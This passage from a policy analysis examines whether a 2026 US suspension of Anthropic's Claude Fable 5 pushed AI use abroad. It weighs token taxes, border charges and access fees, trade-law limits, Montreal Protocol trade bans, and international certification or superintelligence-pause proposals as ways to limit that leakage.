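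Hua's data can't show whether developers moved to other companies' tools. Of the 253 developers who opened pull requests during the suspension, only 84 opened any with a Claude label. The labelled share of all their pull requests fell from 16.5% in the three days Fable was available to 6.7% during the suspension. The share had also been 6.7% before Fable's release, so the drop probably reflects an unusual launch period rather than an exodus. Developers may have tried Fable on more of their work and then returned to their usual mix of tools, some of which could have been foreign.

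Hua also found that losing Fable made little difference to the developers' work. They opened about 5 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable's release. The share merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable was available, with a 95% range from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. This measure is rough and could easily miss a difference in quality, because developers merged 95% of a sample of these changes themselves and more than nine in ten were merged anyway. Still, the finding helps explain why the order might have caused little leakage. Opus 4.8 scored about 11 points below Fable on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, but it was apparently good enough for ordinary work.

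That explanation would not apply to a suspension of every advanced American model. Opus 4.8 would also have been unavailable, and the developers would have had to choose between much weaker domestic systems, foreign ones and doing the work themselves.

### Effects on AI development abroad

The predictions by Christiano and OpenAI were about development more than use, and so far there are only reactions and forecasts about development. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Gordon that the order would increase the use of Chinese open-source models and lead countries in the Middle East and elsewhere to build their own. The founder of the Korean AI company Upstage called for Korea to become as self-reliant as possible. Japan first suggested that it might instead turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, which would have kept the business in the United States.

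Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the order to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary at the time of the leaks, recalls that they sent Europeans looking for alternatives to American technology and that the distrust never went away. The comparison supports a prediction of lasting resentment more than one of lasting relocation, because Europe is still trying to reduce its dependence on American technology companies 13 years later.

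Kerry also counts about 46 governments funding some 135 national AI projects. The count shows how many countries want an alternative, but it can't measure the effect of an order that had ended the day before Kerry's article appeared. To measure that effect, researchers would need to identify which projects governments started or expanded because of the order.

The order could move people as well as money. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's newest models, and the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that it would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos restrictions after two weeks, so the practical disruption was brief. Only hiring and migration data from the following years could show whether the order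 changed anyone's career plans.

### Data that would give a leakage rate

OpenRouter probably has the records for a much better estimate of leakage among its own customers. It could identify the accounts that used Fable between 9 and 12 June and see which models they used afterwards. Similar accounts that used Opus 4.8 but never tried Fable would serve as a comparison group, as they do in Hua's study. GLM-5.2 was available to both groups, so its general appeal would largely cancel out.

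Suppose the Fable accounts had been sending Fable 5 100 billion tokens a week. After the order, their weekly use of Chinese models rises by 40 billion tokens, compared with 25 billion in a comparison group of the same size. The order caused the additional 15 billion, so the leakage rate is 15%. If their use of other American models rose by 60 billion more than the comparison group's, most of the lost activity stayed in the country. The remaining 25 billion would be work that users gave up, did themselves or moved to a service outside OpenRouter.

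Estimating a leakage rate for the whole market would require linking the records of Anthropic, its cloud partners and the companies that gained users. The records would have to include users' locations, because an American switching to GLM raises different policy questions from a German doing so. Anthropic's records from Fable's first three days would help estimate how quickly it would have grown without the suspension, but so short a period of launch excitement is a poor basis for a forecast. Surveys would have to estimate the use of open-weight models on private computers, which company records would miss.

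Researchers could also test the result against what happened after 1 July. If the order had caused users to switch, some should have switched back when Fable returned, and sooner than the comparison group did. Switchers who stayed with a foreign model for months would count as lasting leakage.

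## Tariffs and access fees on foreign AI services

A government that suspends an AI system could try to keep its users from switching to foreign services by charging for them, much as the EU charges for the carbon in imported steel. The main questions about such a charge have already come up in an American debate about taxing AI. Most supporters of the tax want to raise money for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and reducing AI use is a secondary aim at best. But opponents warn, as Europe's cement makers did in 2008, that customers would buy abroad.

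### The proposed token tax

In May 2026 the American investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens. According to Digital Today, a Korean news site, commercial AI providers would pay the tax, while open-source models and models running on personal devices would be exempt. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) describes similar ideas. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggested a 10% surcharge on token bills, roughly what employers pay in payroll taxes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had earlier floated a 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models.

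The writer Dave Friedman replied that a tax on American providers would in effect subsidise foreign ones, because American companies would send their requests abroad to avoid it. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, also objected that the tax would make foreign models more attractive.

A tax on American AI models would push some customers to foreign ones, but how many would depend on the model's price. In June 2026, a million output tokens cost $50 from Claude Fable 5 and $3.48 from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. A tax of 50 cents per million output tokens would add 1% to Fable's price, and customers who already pay 14 times the Chinese price are unlikely to leave over 1%. The same tax would add 14% to the price of an American model that cost as little as DeepSeek's. More customers would switch in that case, because buyers of cheap models compare prices closely.

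Friedman also objected to taxing tokens at all. Their price has been falling about 200-fold a year. If DeepSeek's price fell that much, to just under 2 cents, a 50-cent tax would be almost 29 times the price. Providers also decide how to divide text into tokens, so a company could halve its tax by making each token twice as long. A tax set as a percentage of the bill, like Weinberg's, avoids both problems.

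### Why a charge on production leaks

Suppose an American company and a foreign one sell equally good AI services for $4.00 per million tokens, and both pass any tax on to their customers in full. The table shows what customers would pay under a 50-cent charge, depending on what the US government applies it to.

| What the US charges | US customer, US service | US customer, foreign service | Customer abroad, US service | Customer abroad, foreign service |
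|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| US production | $4.50 | $4.00 | $4.50 | $4.00 |
| US production and imports | $4.50 | $4.50 | $4.50 | $4.00 |
| US use | $4.50 | $4.50 | $4.00 | $4.00 |

A charge on US production makes the American service more expensive than its foreign rival everywhere, which gives customers in the US and abroad a reason to switch. Adding a charge on imports, as the EU does for carbon with CBAM, closes the price gap in the US but leaves American exporters at a disadvantage. If the government also refunded the charge on exports, customers would face the same prices as under a charge on US use.

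A charge on use applies to every token billed to a customer in the US, whoever produced it. The American customer pays $4.50 and the customer abroad pays $4.00 with either provider, so neither saves money by switching. The American company also gains nothing by moving its servers to Canada, because its customers in the US would still owe the charge.

Some customers will use less AI at the higher price, which is a real reduction, not leakage. If Americans use 1 trillion fewer tokens a month and foreign providers gain no customers, the leakage rate is zero. If a production charge instead cuts American providers' output by 3 trillion tokens a month, and foreign rivals supply 2 trillion of those, the rate is 67%.

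A charge on use prevents only the price gap that the tax would otherwise create. It does not offset the advantage of a foreign service that was already cheaper or better. It also does not cover use that moves abroad with the user, for example when a company transfers its customer support from Ohio to Manila. And if Americans bought less AI, chips and data-centre space could become cheaper for everyone else, as fuel does when a large economy burns less of it.

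### Charging at the point of sale

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax on use, charged as a percentage of the customer's token bill and paid to the country where the customer is billed. Greece or Argentina could therefore tax the use of an American model that runs on servers in a third country. Providers with revenue below a threshold would be exempt.

Irwin and colleagues worry that providers would under-report tokens, so they want cloud companies, which already record how much computing their clients use, to check the numbers. An auditor would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, the provider would pay a standard rate based on typical use of that kind of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil. The last resort would be to inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only inspection would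 work today, because the two easier methods are unsolved research problems.

This system is least reliable for the providers that matter most to leakage. A Chinese company that runs its model in its own data centre has no American cloud company to report on it. Because the tax is a share of the bill, tax inspectors could still start from invoices and card payments, without counting tokens.

To avoid discouraging investment, the proposal also exempts AI that businesses buy to produce something else. That is reasonable for a tax meant to raise revenue, but in a suspension it would let a bank or a software company switch to a foreign model without paying the tax. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge another gap, open-weight models that companies run on their own computers.

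#### A simulation of the relocation argument

Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tested the objection with a model of a country, much like Britain, that imports its AI from a foreign company. A 10% levy on AI revenue earned in the country raised revenue equal to about 3.7% of national output. The figure stayed the same when the share of computing done inside the country fell from 100% to 20%. Wossnig concludes that Friedman and Luckey are right about a US tax on US providers, but wrong about a tax on AI sales in a country that imports its AI.

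This result is less of a test than it seems. A levy on sales in Britain doesn't depend on where the servers are, so moving the servers in the simulation could not have reduced it, as Wossnig more or less acknowledges. The simulation also has no rival AI provider for customers to switch to, although Friedman and Luckey had predicted that customers would switch.

In a second, more informative experiment, Wossnig let the foreign owner book some of its British income in a low-tax country, as multinationals often do. With all the taxes in place, revenue fell by almost a third, from about 7.6% of output to 5.3%, as the owner became better at shifting income. The servers' location made no difference. A charge on the customer's bill should be harder to avoid in this way, because it depends on the customer's address rather than where the seller reports its income.

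### Taxes on data centres

Several proposals from the summer of 2026 would tax AI data centres. Senator Mark Warner's bill would stop companies from deducting the full cost of equipment for these centres in the year they buy it. Senator Ron Wyden proposed the same, along with a tax on the gross receipts of data-centre operators in the US. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, also describes a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. At that rate, a 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would owe about $8.8 million.

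These are all charges on production. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson point out that neither Warner's nor Wyden's proposal covers data centres outside the US, so either could push investment abroad. They write for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that wants the tax code to treat all investment alike. They estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run, but they don't estimate how many data centres would move.

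Warner's bill would probably cause few companies to move, because it mainly makes them pay tax sooner and adds little to what they pay in the long run. Wyden's tax could cause more to move because, although Wyden suggests a rate in the low single digits, it applies to sales before expenses. A 4% rate would take 40% of the profit of an operator with a 10% profit margin, and an operator with a 2% margin would owe twice its profit.

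Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, warns that if the US blocks data centres, the business will go overseas. He also expects companies to keep building in the US without subsidies because demand is so strong. The two predictions are compatible because a company that can absorb a moderate extra cost would still have to build elsewhere under a ban.

Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that companies can respond to a data-centre tax by moving their computing to another state or country. They see this as a reason to tax consumption, which is harder to relocate. But a tax on token use largely misses the training of new models, and it could encourage companies to develop AI in-house rather than pay for someone else's. Faivre and Cen therefore suggest that governments may need to combine several taxes.

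### Representative Casar's bill

The most detailed token tax before Congress is in the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Greg Casar introduced on 6 August. The tax would fund public jobs in areas such as childcare and construction. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that large AI companies would owe 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%.

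A company that sells $100 million worth of tokens for $100 million would owe $3 million, based on its revenue. If it sold the same tokens for $20 million, perhaps because it gave most of them away to attract users, it would owe $2 million, based on their value. Casar said in a newspaper interview, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, that taxing the higher amount would stop companies from lowering their tax by redefining the token.

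How much the tax would leak depends on whether foreign companies would owe it on sales to Americans and whether American companies would owe it on sales abroad. The summary in the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) mentions neither case. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026) defines the taxpayer as a company that develops a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind most AI services, or sells access to one. On its face, that definition could include foreign sellers. But if the tax also applied to American companies' exports, it would put them at a disadvantage abroad, as in the third row of the table.

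Two of the bill's details would reduce leakage. First, the revenue measure includes some transactions between affiliated companies, so an American developer would find it harder to avoid the tax by selling through a foreign subsidiary. Second, a company that uses an open-weight model to cut its workforce costs would owe the tax itself. An American company that replaced staff with a downloaded Chinese model would therefore have to pay, if the government could prove why the company had cut the jobs.

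At 2% or 3%, the tax would be too low to drive many customers abroad or to change how much AI they use. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that any AI tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. Wossnig's simulation fits this argument. Revenue kept rising as the levy went up to 40%, even when the AI company cut back in response, which means much of the taxed activity continued. A charge that perfectly enforced a suspension would collect nothing, because its aim would be to stop the activity rather than raise money from it.

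### A suspension has no price to copy

CBAM can match the price of an EU allowance, but an AI suspension leaves no domestic price to match. Before the June 2026 order, an American could buy a million output tokens from Fable for $50. During the suspension, the public could not buy them at any price. Applying the same terms to foreign providers would therefore mean banning them.

A government that preferred a charge would have to choose the amount itself. Economists estimate the harm that a tonne of CO2 causes, but a similar estimate for the average token would be little help in setting the charge, even if someone could calculate it, because almost all tokens cause no harm and a few could contribute to a disaster.

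The old price of the suspended service is easier to find. The table shows how several charges would change June 2026 prices per million output tokens.

| Charge | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.48 | $50.00 |
| 3% of the price | $3.58 | $51.50 |
| 10% of the price | $3.83 | $55.00 |
| 50 cents | $3.98 | $50.50 |
| $46.52 | $50.00 | $96.52 |

Raising DeepSeek's price to Fable's $50 would require a charge of $46.52, or 1,337%. Even that might not end the use of foreign models, because Fable's customers had been willing to pay $50 and might pay it again for an equally good foreign model. If the foreign model were weaker, some would not buy it, but others would pay the same price for a worse service.

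A charge deters only the buyers who value the foreign service at less than its price plus the charge. Suppose a lawyer needs 20,000 output tokens to draft a contract. They cost 7 cents at DeepSeek's June price, and $1 with the charge of $46.52 per million tokens. If the alternative is an hour of a paralegal's time at $40, the lawyer will keep using the model until the charge reaches almost $2,000 per million tokens. A student who wants help with a poem would stop at a much lower charge.

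A charge removes the least valuable uses first, and these may also be the least dangerous. A price of $50 would hardly deter the foreign military intelligence services that worried the US government in June. It matters less which uses a carbon price removes, because every tonne of carbon does the same damage.

A charge makes more sense if the government can tolerate some foreign use, for instance because it mainly wants to limit how much money foreign developers gain from the suspension. In the earlier example with a 30% leakage rate, foreign services gain 3 trillion tokens a month. If a charge of $10 per million tokens halved that gain, the leakage rate would fall to 15%, and the government would collect $15 million a month. Whether $10 would be enough depends on how strongly customers respond to price. The June suspension provides little evidence on this because it changed which models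 people could buy without changing their prices.

The government could also charge foreign providers a yearly access fee for a licence to serve its residents. A $100 million fee works out to $2 per million tokens for a provider that sells 50 trillion tokens a year, but $100 for one that sells 1 trillion. Small providers would leave the market. A large provider that had paid would have no reason to limit its sales, because the fee wouldn't rise with the number of tokens sold. The fee would therefore concentrate foreign use among a few companies, which might make them easier to supervise, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce use by much.

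Neither a tariff nor an access fee would do much to stop AI development from moving abroad. A foreign developer would earn less from the suspending country, but could still train its models and sell them everywhere else. CBAM similarly does little to stop factories that serve other markets from moving.

### Collecting the charge without customs officers

AI services don't pass through a port as steel does, but governments already tax other digital services from abroad. Faivre and Cen note that many countries outside the US treat these services as taxable consumption and have the seller collect the tax at checkout.

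In the EU, a foreign company that sells digital services to consumers must charge value added tax (VAT) at the rate of the customer's country. It can register in one member state and pay the VAT for all of them there. It determines where a customer lives from evidence such as the billing address, bank location and IP address. If a customer buys through an app store or another online marketplace, the marketplace usually has to collect the tax. OpenRouter could have a similar duty for the models it offers. Its role would then resemble that of the "first deliverer" in California's electricity market, with the advantage that OpenRouter knows which model it sent each request to.

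This works well for VAT partly because customers have little to gain by cheating, since pretending to live in another EU country might save them only a few percentage points. With a charge of 1,337%, a false address would save most of the bill, and customers could hide their location with a virtual private network and a foreign payment card.

A charge on foreign AI services would be harder to collect from businesses. When a European company buys a digital service from abroad, the seller usually charges no VAT and the buyer declares it instead. Most buyers do so willingly, because they can deduct the same amount on the same tax return and end up paying nothing. A charge meant to discourage the use of foreign AI could not be deductible, or it would have no effect on businesses. Companies could therefore save money by not reporting their foreign AI use. The tax office could look for payments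 to AI providers in company accounts, but it would have trouble spotting AI that a foreign subsidiary buys for the whole group.

Some countries have also introduced digital services taxes on the revenue that large technology companies earn from local users. The UK's rate is 2%. Wossnig notes that the UK chose to tax revenue because it is harder to shift abroad than profit. These taxes are fairly easy to collect because they apply to a few very large companies, most of which have offices, bank accounts and advertisers in the country.

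A foreign AI company that sells only over the internet may have no local assets. If it refused to pay the charge, the government could tell banks and card networks to stop payments to it, or tell internet providers to block it. Enforcing the charge on such a company therefore depends on the government's ability to cut it off, which a ban would also require.

The government would also have to decide which services to tax. A token tax on all domestic use can apply regardless of where a model comes from, but a charge that supports a suspension would apply only to foreign models comparable to the suspended one. Officials would therefore need to test new models and keep an up-to-date list of those covered. Providers could respond by selling a version just weak enough not to count as comparable.

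### Trade law and retaliation

In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they renewed the promise every few years until it lapsed in March 2026. The lapse removed one legal obstacle to a tariff on foreign AI services, but some countries have made the same promise in smaller trade agreements, such as the trans-Pacific CPTPP. The WTO promise never covered internal taxes such as VAT, so it did not prevent a token tax on all domestic use.

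The WTO's agreement on services is a bigger obstacle. A country must not treat foreign services less favourably than "like" domestic ones in the sectors it has agreed to open. Many countries, including the US and EU members, have opened computer services, although lawyers could argue about which AI services that includes. A tax at the same rate on all AI use in the country would be fairly easy to defend, but a tariff only on foreign AI would be much harder.

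Under a suspension, whether the charge discriminates against foreign providers depends on which domestic model counts as "like" the foreign one. The government is treating the foreign model better than the suspended domestic model, because customers can still buy it at a price, but worse than the weaker domestic models that remain on sale without a charge. Foreign providers would choose the weaker models as the comparison. The government would have to show that the suspended model is the right one, which would be easier if it had defined the suspended class by a measurable capability.

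Even if it lost that argument, the government could invoke exceptions for measures that protect public order, human life or essential security. A charge would be awkward to defend on those grounds, because a complaining country could ask why a service too dangerous for domestic companies to sell becomes acceptable once a foreign company has paid a fee. A charge does restrict trade less than a ban, which counts in its favour.

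Retaliation may be a more immediate concern than a WTO ruling, which can take years. Between 2019 and 2021 the US investigated digital taxes in six countries, including France, Italy and the UK. According to Wossnig, the US decided on 25% tariffs, then suspended them during international tax negotiations. In early 2025 a presidential memorandum called for the investigations to resume. Canada has since repealed its digital tax, India has dropped a similar levy and Italy has agreed to reform its own.

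Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries that introduced a token tax together would be harder to intimidate. They cite the EU's data protection law and AI Act, which the EU adopted despite American opposition. But the EU has a very large market, and neither law is a tax. The UK's 2% levy drew a threat of 25% tariffs, so a charge of several hundred per cent on American AI could provoke a much stronger response. If the US put such a charge on Chinese models, China could retaliate against American exports unrelated to AI.

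## Bans on foreign AI services and on goods made with them

An AI suspension sets no domestic price for a border charge to match, so the equivalent border measure is an import ban, which forbids foreign companies to sell the service just as the suspension forbids domestic ones. With a ban, the government doesn't have to put a price on something it considers too dangerous to sell, and customers who value the service highly can't get it by paying a charge.

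The closest precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members banned imports of these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, along with some products that contained them. They also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, and decided that they couldn't enforce such a ban. A ban on goods made with AI would be hard to enforce for the same reason, because an AI model can help to design a car without leaving any trace in it.

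### The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which factories used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and the cleaning of electronics, and halons, which put out fires. Like CO2, they do the same damage wherever they escape. According to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the trade rules were meant to get every country to join the treaty and to stop production from moving to those that didn't. Duncan Brack reports that the negotiators later disagreed about which aim mattered more.

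The treaty limits both production and consumption, and it defines consumption so that trade can't hide it:

consumption = production + imports − exports

From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members from their reported consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes of CFCs and sold 20 to a non-member had to report consumption of 100 tonnes instead of 80, which gave it a reason to persuade its customers to join.

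The restrictions on trade with non-members are in UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty text published by the UN Environment Programme. They have three tiers, each with a rough counterpart in AI:

| What the restriction covers | Example | What members did | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemicals | A tank of CFCs | Banned imports from January 1990 | A foreign AI service sold online |
| Products containing them | A refrigerator with CFC coolant | Agreed a list of products, in force from May 1992 | An app with a foreign model inside |
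| Products made with them | A circuit board cleaned with CFCs | Decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible | A car designed with a foreign model |

At first, the ban on the chemicals treated non-members more strictly than members. In 1990 members could still make CFCs, and the original treaty required them only to halve production by 1998, but they couldn't import any from non-members. The terms became more equal as members tightened their own limits, and rich countries phased out CFCs by the end of 1995. A non-member could also avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits, much as countries whose carbon markets are fully linked to the EU's are exempt from CBAM.

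The list of products containing CFCs or halons had six categories, including refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners, aerosols and fire extinguishers. Customs officers could recognise most of these goods. Members never drew up similar lists for chemicals they added to the treaty later, because they were about to phase those out anyway and the main producers had already joined.

### Why members gave up on goods made with CFCs

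The treaty gave members until January 1994 to decide whether they could restrict goods made with CFCs or halons but not containing them. Their expert panel advised against such restrictions in July 1993, in a paper included in UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993).

The panel objected mainly that nobody could reliably identify the goods. A solvent that cleans a circuit board leaves little or no residue. Laboratories could find traces in a few products, but testing could destroy the product, and there was no agreed test or threshold for how much residue would count as "made with". Inspectors could visit factories instead, but only if the exporting companies and their governments cooperated. Product codes would not help customs officers choose what to test, since almost any product might contain a component made with the chemicals.

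The panel also expected a ban to bring little benefit. It could not have applied until about late 1996, after rich countries had phased out both CFCs and halons, and by 1993 almost every country that made such goods on a large scale had joined the treaty. The treaty's members accepted the panel's advice in UNEP's *Decision V/17*, where they called a ban not feasible "at this stage" and asked the panel to review the question regularly.

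Steel shows no trace of its embedded emissions either, yet the EU charges for them. It can do so because CBAM covers a short list of goods, and importers without a verified report pay according to a default value. The treaty's members could similarly have presumed that every circuit board from a non-member was made with CFCs unless the exporter proved otherwise, but they would have had to do this for a huge range of goods. A charge also rewards partial improvement, because a mill that cuts its emissions by a tenth saves its customers money. A ban would still exclude a factory that cut its use of CFCs by a tenth, so the factory would have more reason to hide its remaining use.

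### Whether the restrictions drew countries in

South Korea, which joined the treaty in 1992, is the clearest case of a country that did so partly because of trade. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching to substitutes to cost much more than the aid on offer. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets.

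Electronics cleaned with CFCs don't contain them, so much of this threat must have come from the ban on goods made with CFCs, which members were still considering. Korea joined a year before members dropped the idea. The threat may therefore have worked because exporters didn't yet know that members couldn't enforce such a ban.

For many other countries, money seems to have mattered more. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined until after a 1990 meeting in London, where members agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of complying. India and China had made their membership conditional on such help. The fund started with $160 million for 1991–93, and members added $80 million when those two countries joined. Developing countries also got ten more years than rich ones to phase out the chemicals. Joining did not mean an immediate cut, and Korea used about 14% more CFCs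 and halons in 1994 than in 1986.

The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the restrictions from those of the money, but that together they gave countries a strong incentive to join. The restrictions became more powerful as the treaty grew, because non-members had fewer countries left to trade with. By 1997 the treaty had 163 members, and the 24 countries outside it had a combined population of only about 120 million. The OECD found very few documented cases of factories moving abroad to escape the rules. Negotiators of a planned treaty on plastic pollution have considered similar restrictions. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note on that treaty, presents them as a way to encourage countries to ratify and to prevent free riding.

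This is encouraging for a broad agreement on AI, but much less so for one country acting alone. A single government can close only its own market, and foreign developers can keep selling everywhere else. CFC users also found substitutes faster and more cheaply than they had expected, and some substitutes cost less than CFCs. An AI system may have no harmless substitute if the government suspended it because of what it can do. Even with substitutes available, smugglers traded about 20,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals a year in the late 1990s.

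### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying trade restrictions to AI through an International AI Organization. The organisation would set minimum safety standards and certify countries, not companies or products. A country would qualify by writing the standards into law and showing that it could enforce them. The standards might require licences for large AI developers, for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and for training runs above a threshold such as 10^24 calculations.

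Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other things needed to build AI.

The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines, but leaves punishment to national regulators. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of the agency's standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the US. China and the EU have related rules, so a country that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets has to supervise them properly.

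The other main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The rise is good evidence that outside pressure can change national laws, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much money laundering the task force has prevented.

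#### Incentives to join and enforce

Countries would join mainly to gain access to the markets of certified countries. Joining could also be cheap, because the organisation would offer to monitor AI companies for governments that can't afford their own regulator. Countries with leading developers would keep monitoring those companies themselves, which would make it harder for rivals to learn trade secrets through inspections.

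Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept importing from uncertified countries would lose its own certification. This would give governments a reason to enforce the treaty, which they often prefer to leave to others because punishing a trading partner is expensive. If a large market left the scheme, however, others might follow, since they would lose more trade by staying and gain less.

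The proposal is for common safety standards, but a group of countries could use the same structure for a suspension by certifying only countries that had suspended the same systems. Fewer governments would probably agree to a suspension than to licensing, so the certified market would be smaller and the incentive to join it weaker.

#### The measurement problem

A ban on goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI depends on how the goods were made. An engineer might ask a foreign model to improve a car door and then revise the result by hand, and customs officers would find no evidence of the model's use in the finished door. They would also need a rule for how much AI use is too much. It would be strange to ban a factory's toys because it used a foreign model only to translate its invoices, but the factory could use the same model to design the toys.

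Trager and colleagues point out that other industries trace goods that look identical. The Forest Stewardship Council, for example, certifies wood by following it through every company that handles it. They add that developers can mark digital files to show where they came from. This could work for pictures or software, but a metal door made from a marked design file doesn't carry the mark.

Certifying whole countries would solve part of this problem. A certified country's regulator would supervise AI use at home, so customs officers elsewhere could accept its goods without examining how each company worked. But the car door might contain parts from several countries, and a company in a certified country could secretly use an uncertified model. For goods from uncertified countries, officials would have to choose between trusting the exporter's paperwork and banning everything. A total ban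 would require no test for AI use, but it would do great damage to the countries imposing it if a country as large as China remained uncertified.

A narrower ban on foreign AI services, and on software that contains a foreign model, would be easier to enforce, but it would leave finished goods uncovered, much as CBAM does. A domestic carmaker would lose access to the suspended model, while its foreign competitors could keep designing cars with it and selling them in the same market.

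#### Trade law

A ban also has a legal advantage over a charge if it applies equally to domestic and foreign services. Trager and colleagues think that AI trade restrictions could qualify for the exceptions in trade law for safety, health and national security. They describe a WTO test that would require a country to show that its aim was important, that the ban contributed to it, and that no reasonable alternative would restrict trade less. Following an international standard would help the country's case.

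A ban would have to treat foreign and domestic providers equally. In a 2005 decision on online gambling, the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the US could restrict a service to protect public morals, but ruled that it had not shown that it applied the same restrictions to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. In June 2026 the US let a group of trusted partners use Claude Mythos 5 while its order was still in force. If a suspension had a similar exemption for domestic companies only, foreign providers could make the same complaint.

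### Non-members in plans to stop superintelligence

Other proposals rely less on inspecting goods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the US and China, to stop the development of AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers such AI likely to cause human extinction. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 calculations, the level at which Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence. It would also restrict some research, but people could keep using existing AI.

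They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. These estimates date from 2025, and the American lead now seems shorter in at least some areas.

Scher and colleagues would first offer countries outside the agreement security and access to computing for permitted uses. If those countries refused, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and withhold AI chips and the equipment for making them. As a last resort, members would disrupt a non-member's attempt to build superintelligence. Trager and colleagues would make it unprofitable to stay outside, while Scher and colleagues would also make it difficult to build the technology there. Chips are easier to count than goods made with AI, because frontier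 training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But the plan depends on cooperation between the US and China, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist yet.

#### ControlAI's case against acting alone

Leahy and Alfour, writing for the campaign group ControlAI in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, also want a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, but oppose a ban on new data centres in the US alone. They expect American companies to respond by building abroad, for example in the United Arab Emirates, or by getting more out of their existing data centres. The cost of training a model as capable as GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, has fallen from about $43,000 to about $73. Chinese companies would also carry on.

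Leahy and Alfour call a domestic data-centre ban "unilateral disarmament", because data centres and current AI systems are useful to the economy and the military. They still support unilateral bans on superintelligence, which they consider a threat to any country that builds it. For everything else, they want agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, with export controls, sanctions and tariffs for those that break the rules.

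By this reasoning, a country should not suspend a system like Claude Fable 5 on its own, because it would give up something useful without stopping anyone else. The argument is convincing if the government wants to prevent superintelligence everywhere, but weaker if it wants to prevent a nearer harm at home and foreign systems can't yet do the same damage. Acting alone also doesn't rule out a later agreement. The US banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and then pushed for international controls. But the US gave up much less than it would by suspending its best AI.

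### American moves against Chinese models

The US is already debating a partial ban on foreign AI, though not in connection with a suspension. In November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment.

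The report makes 12 recommendations, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The chairmen also want the US to develop its own open-weight models. Congress has also been considering a milder measure that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

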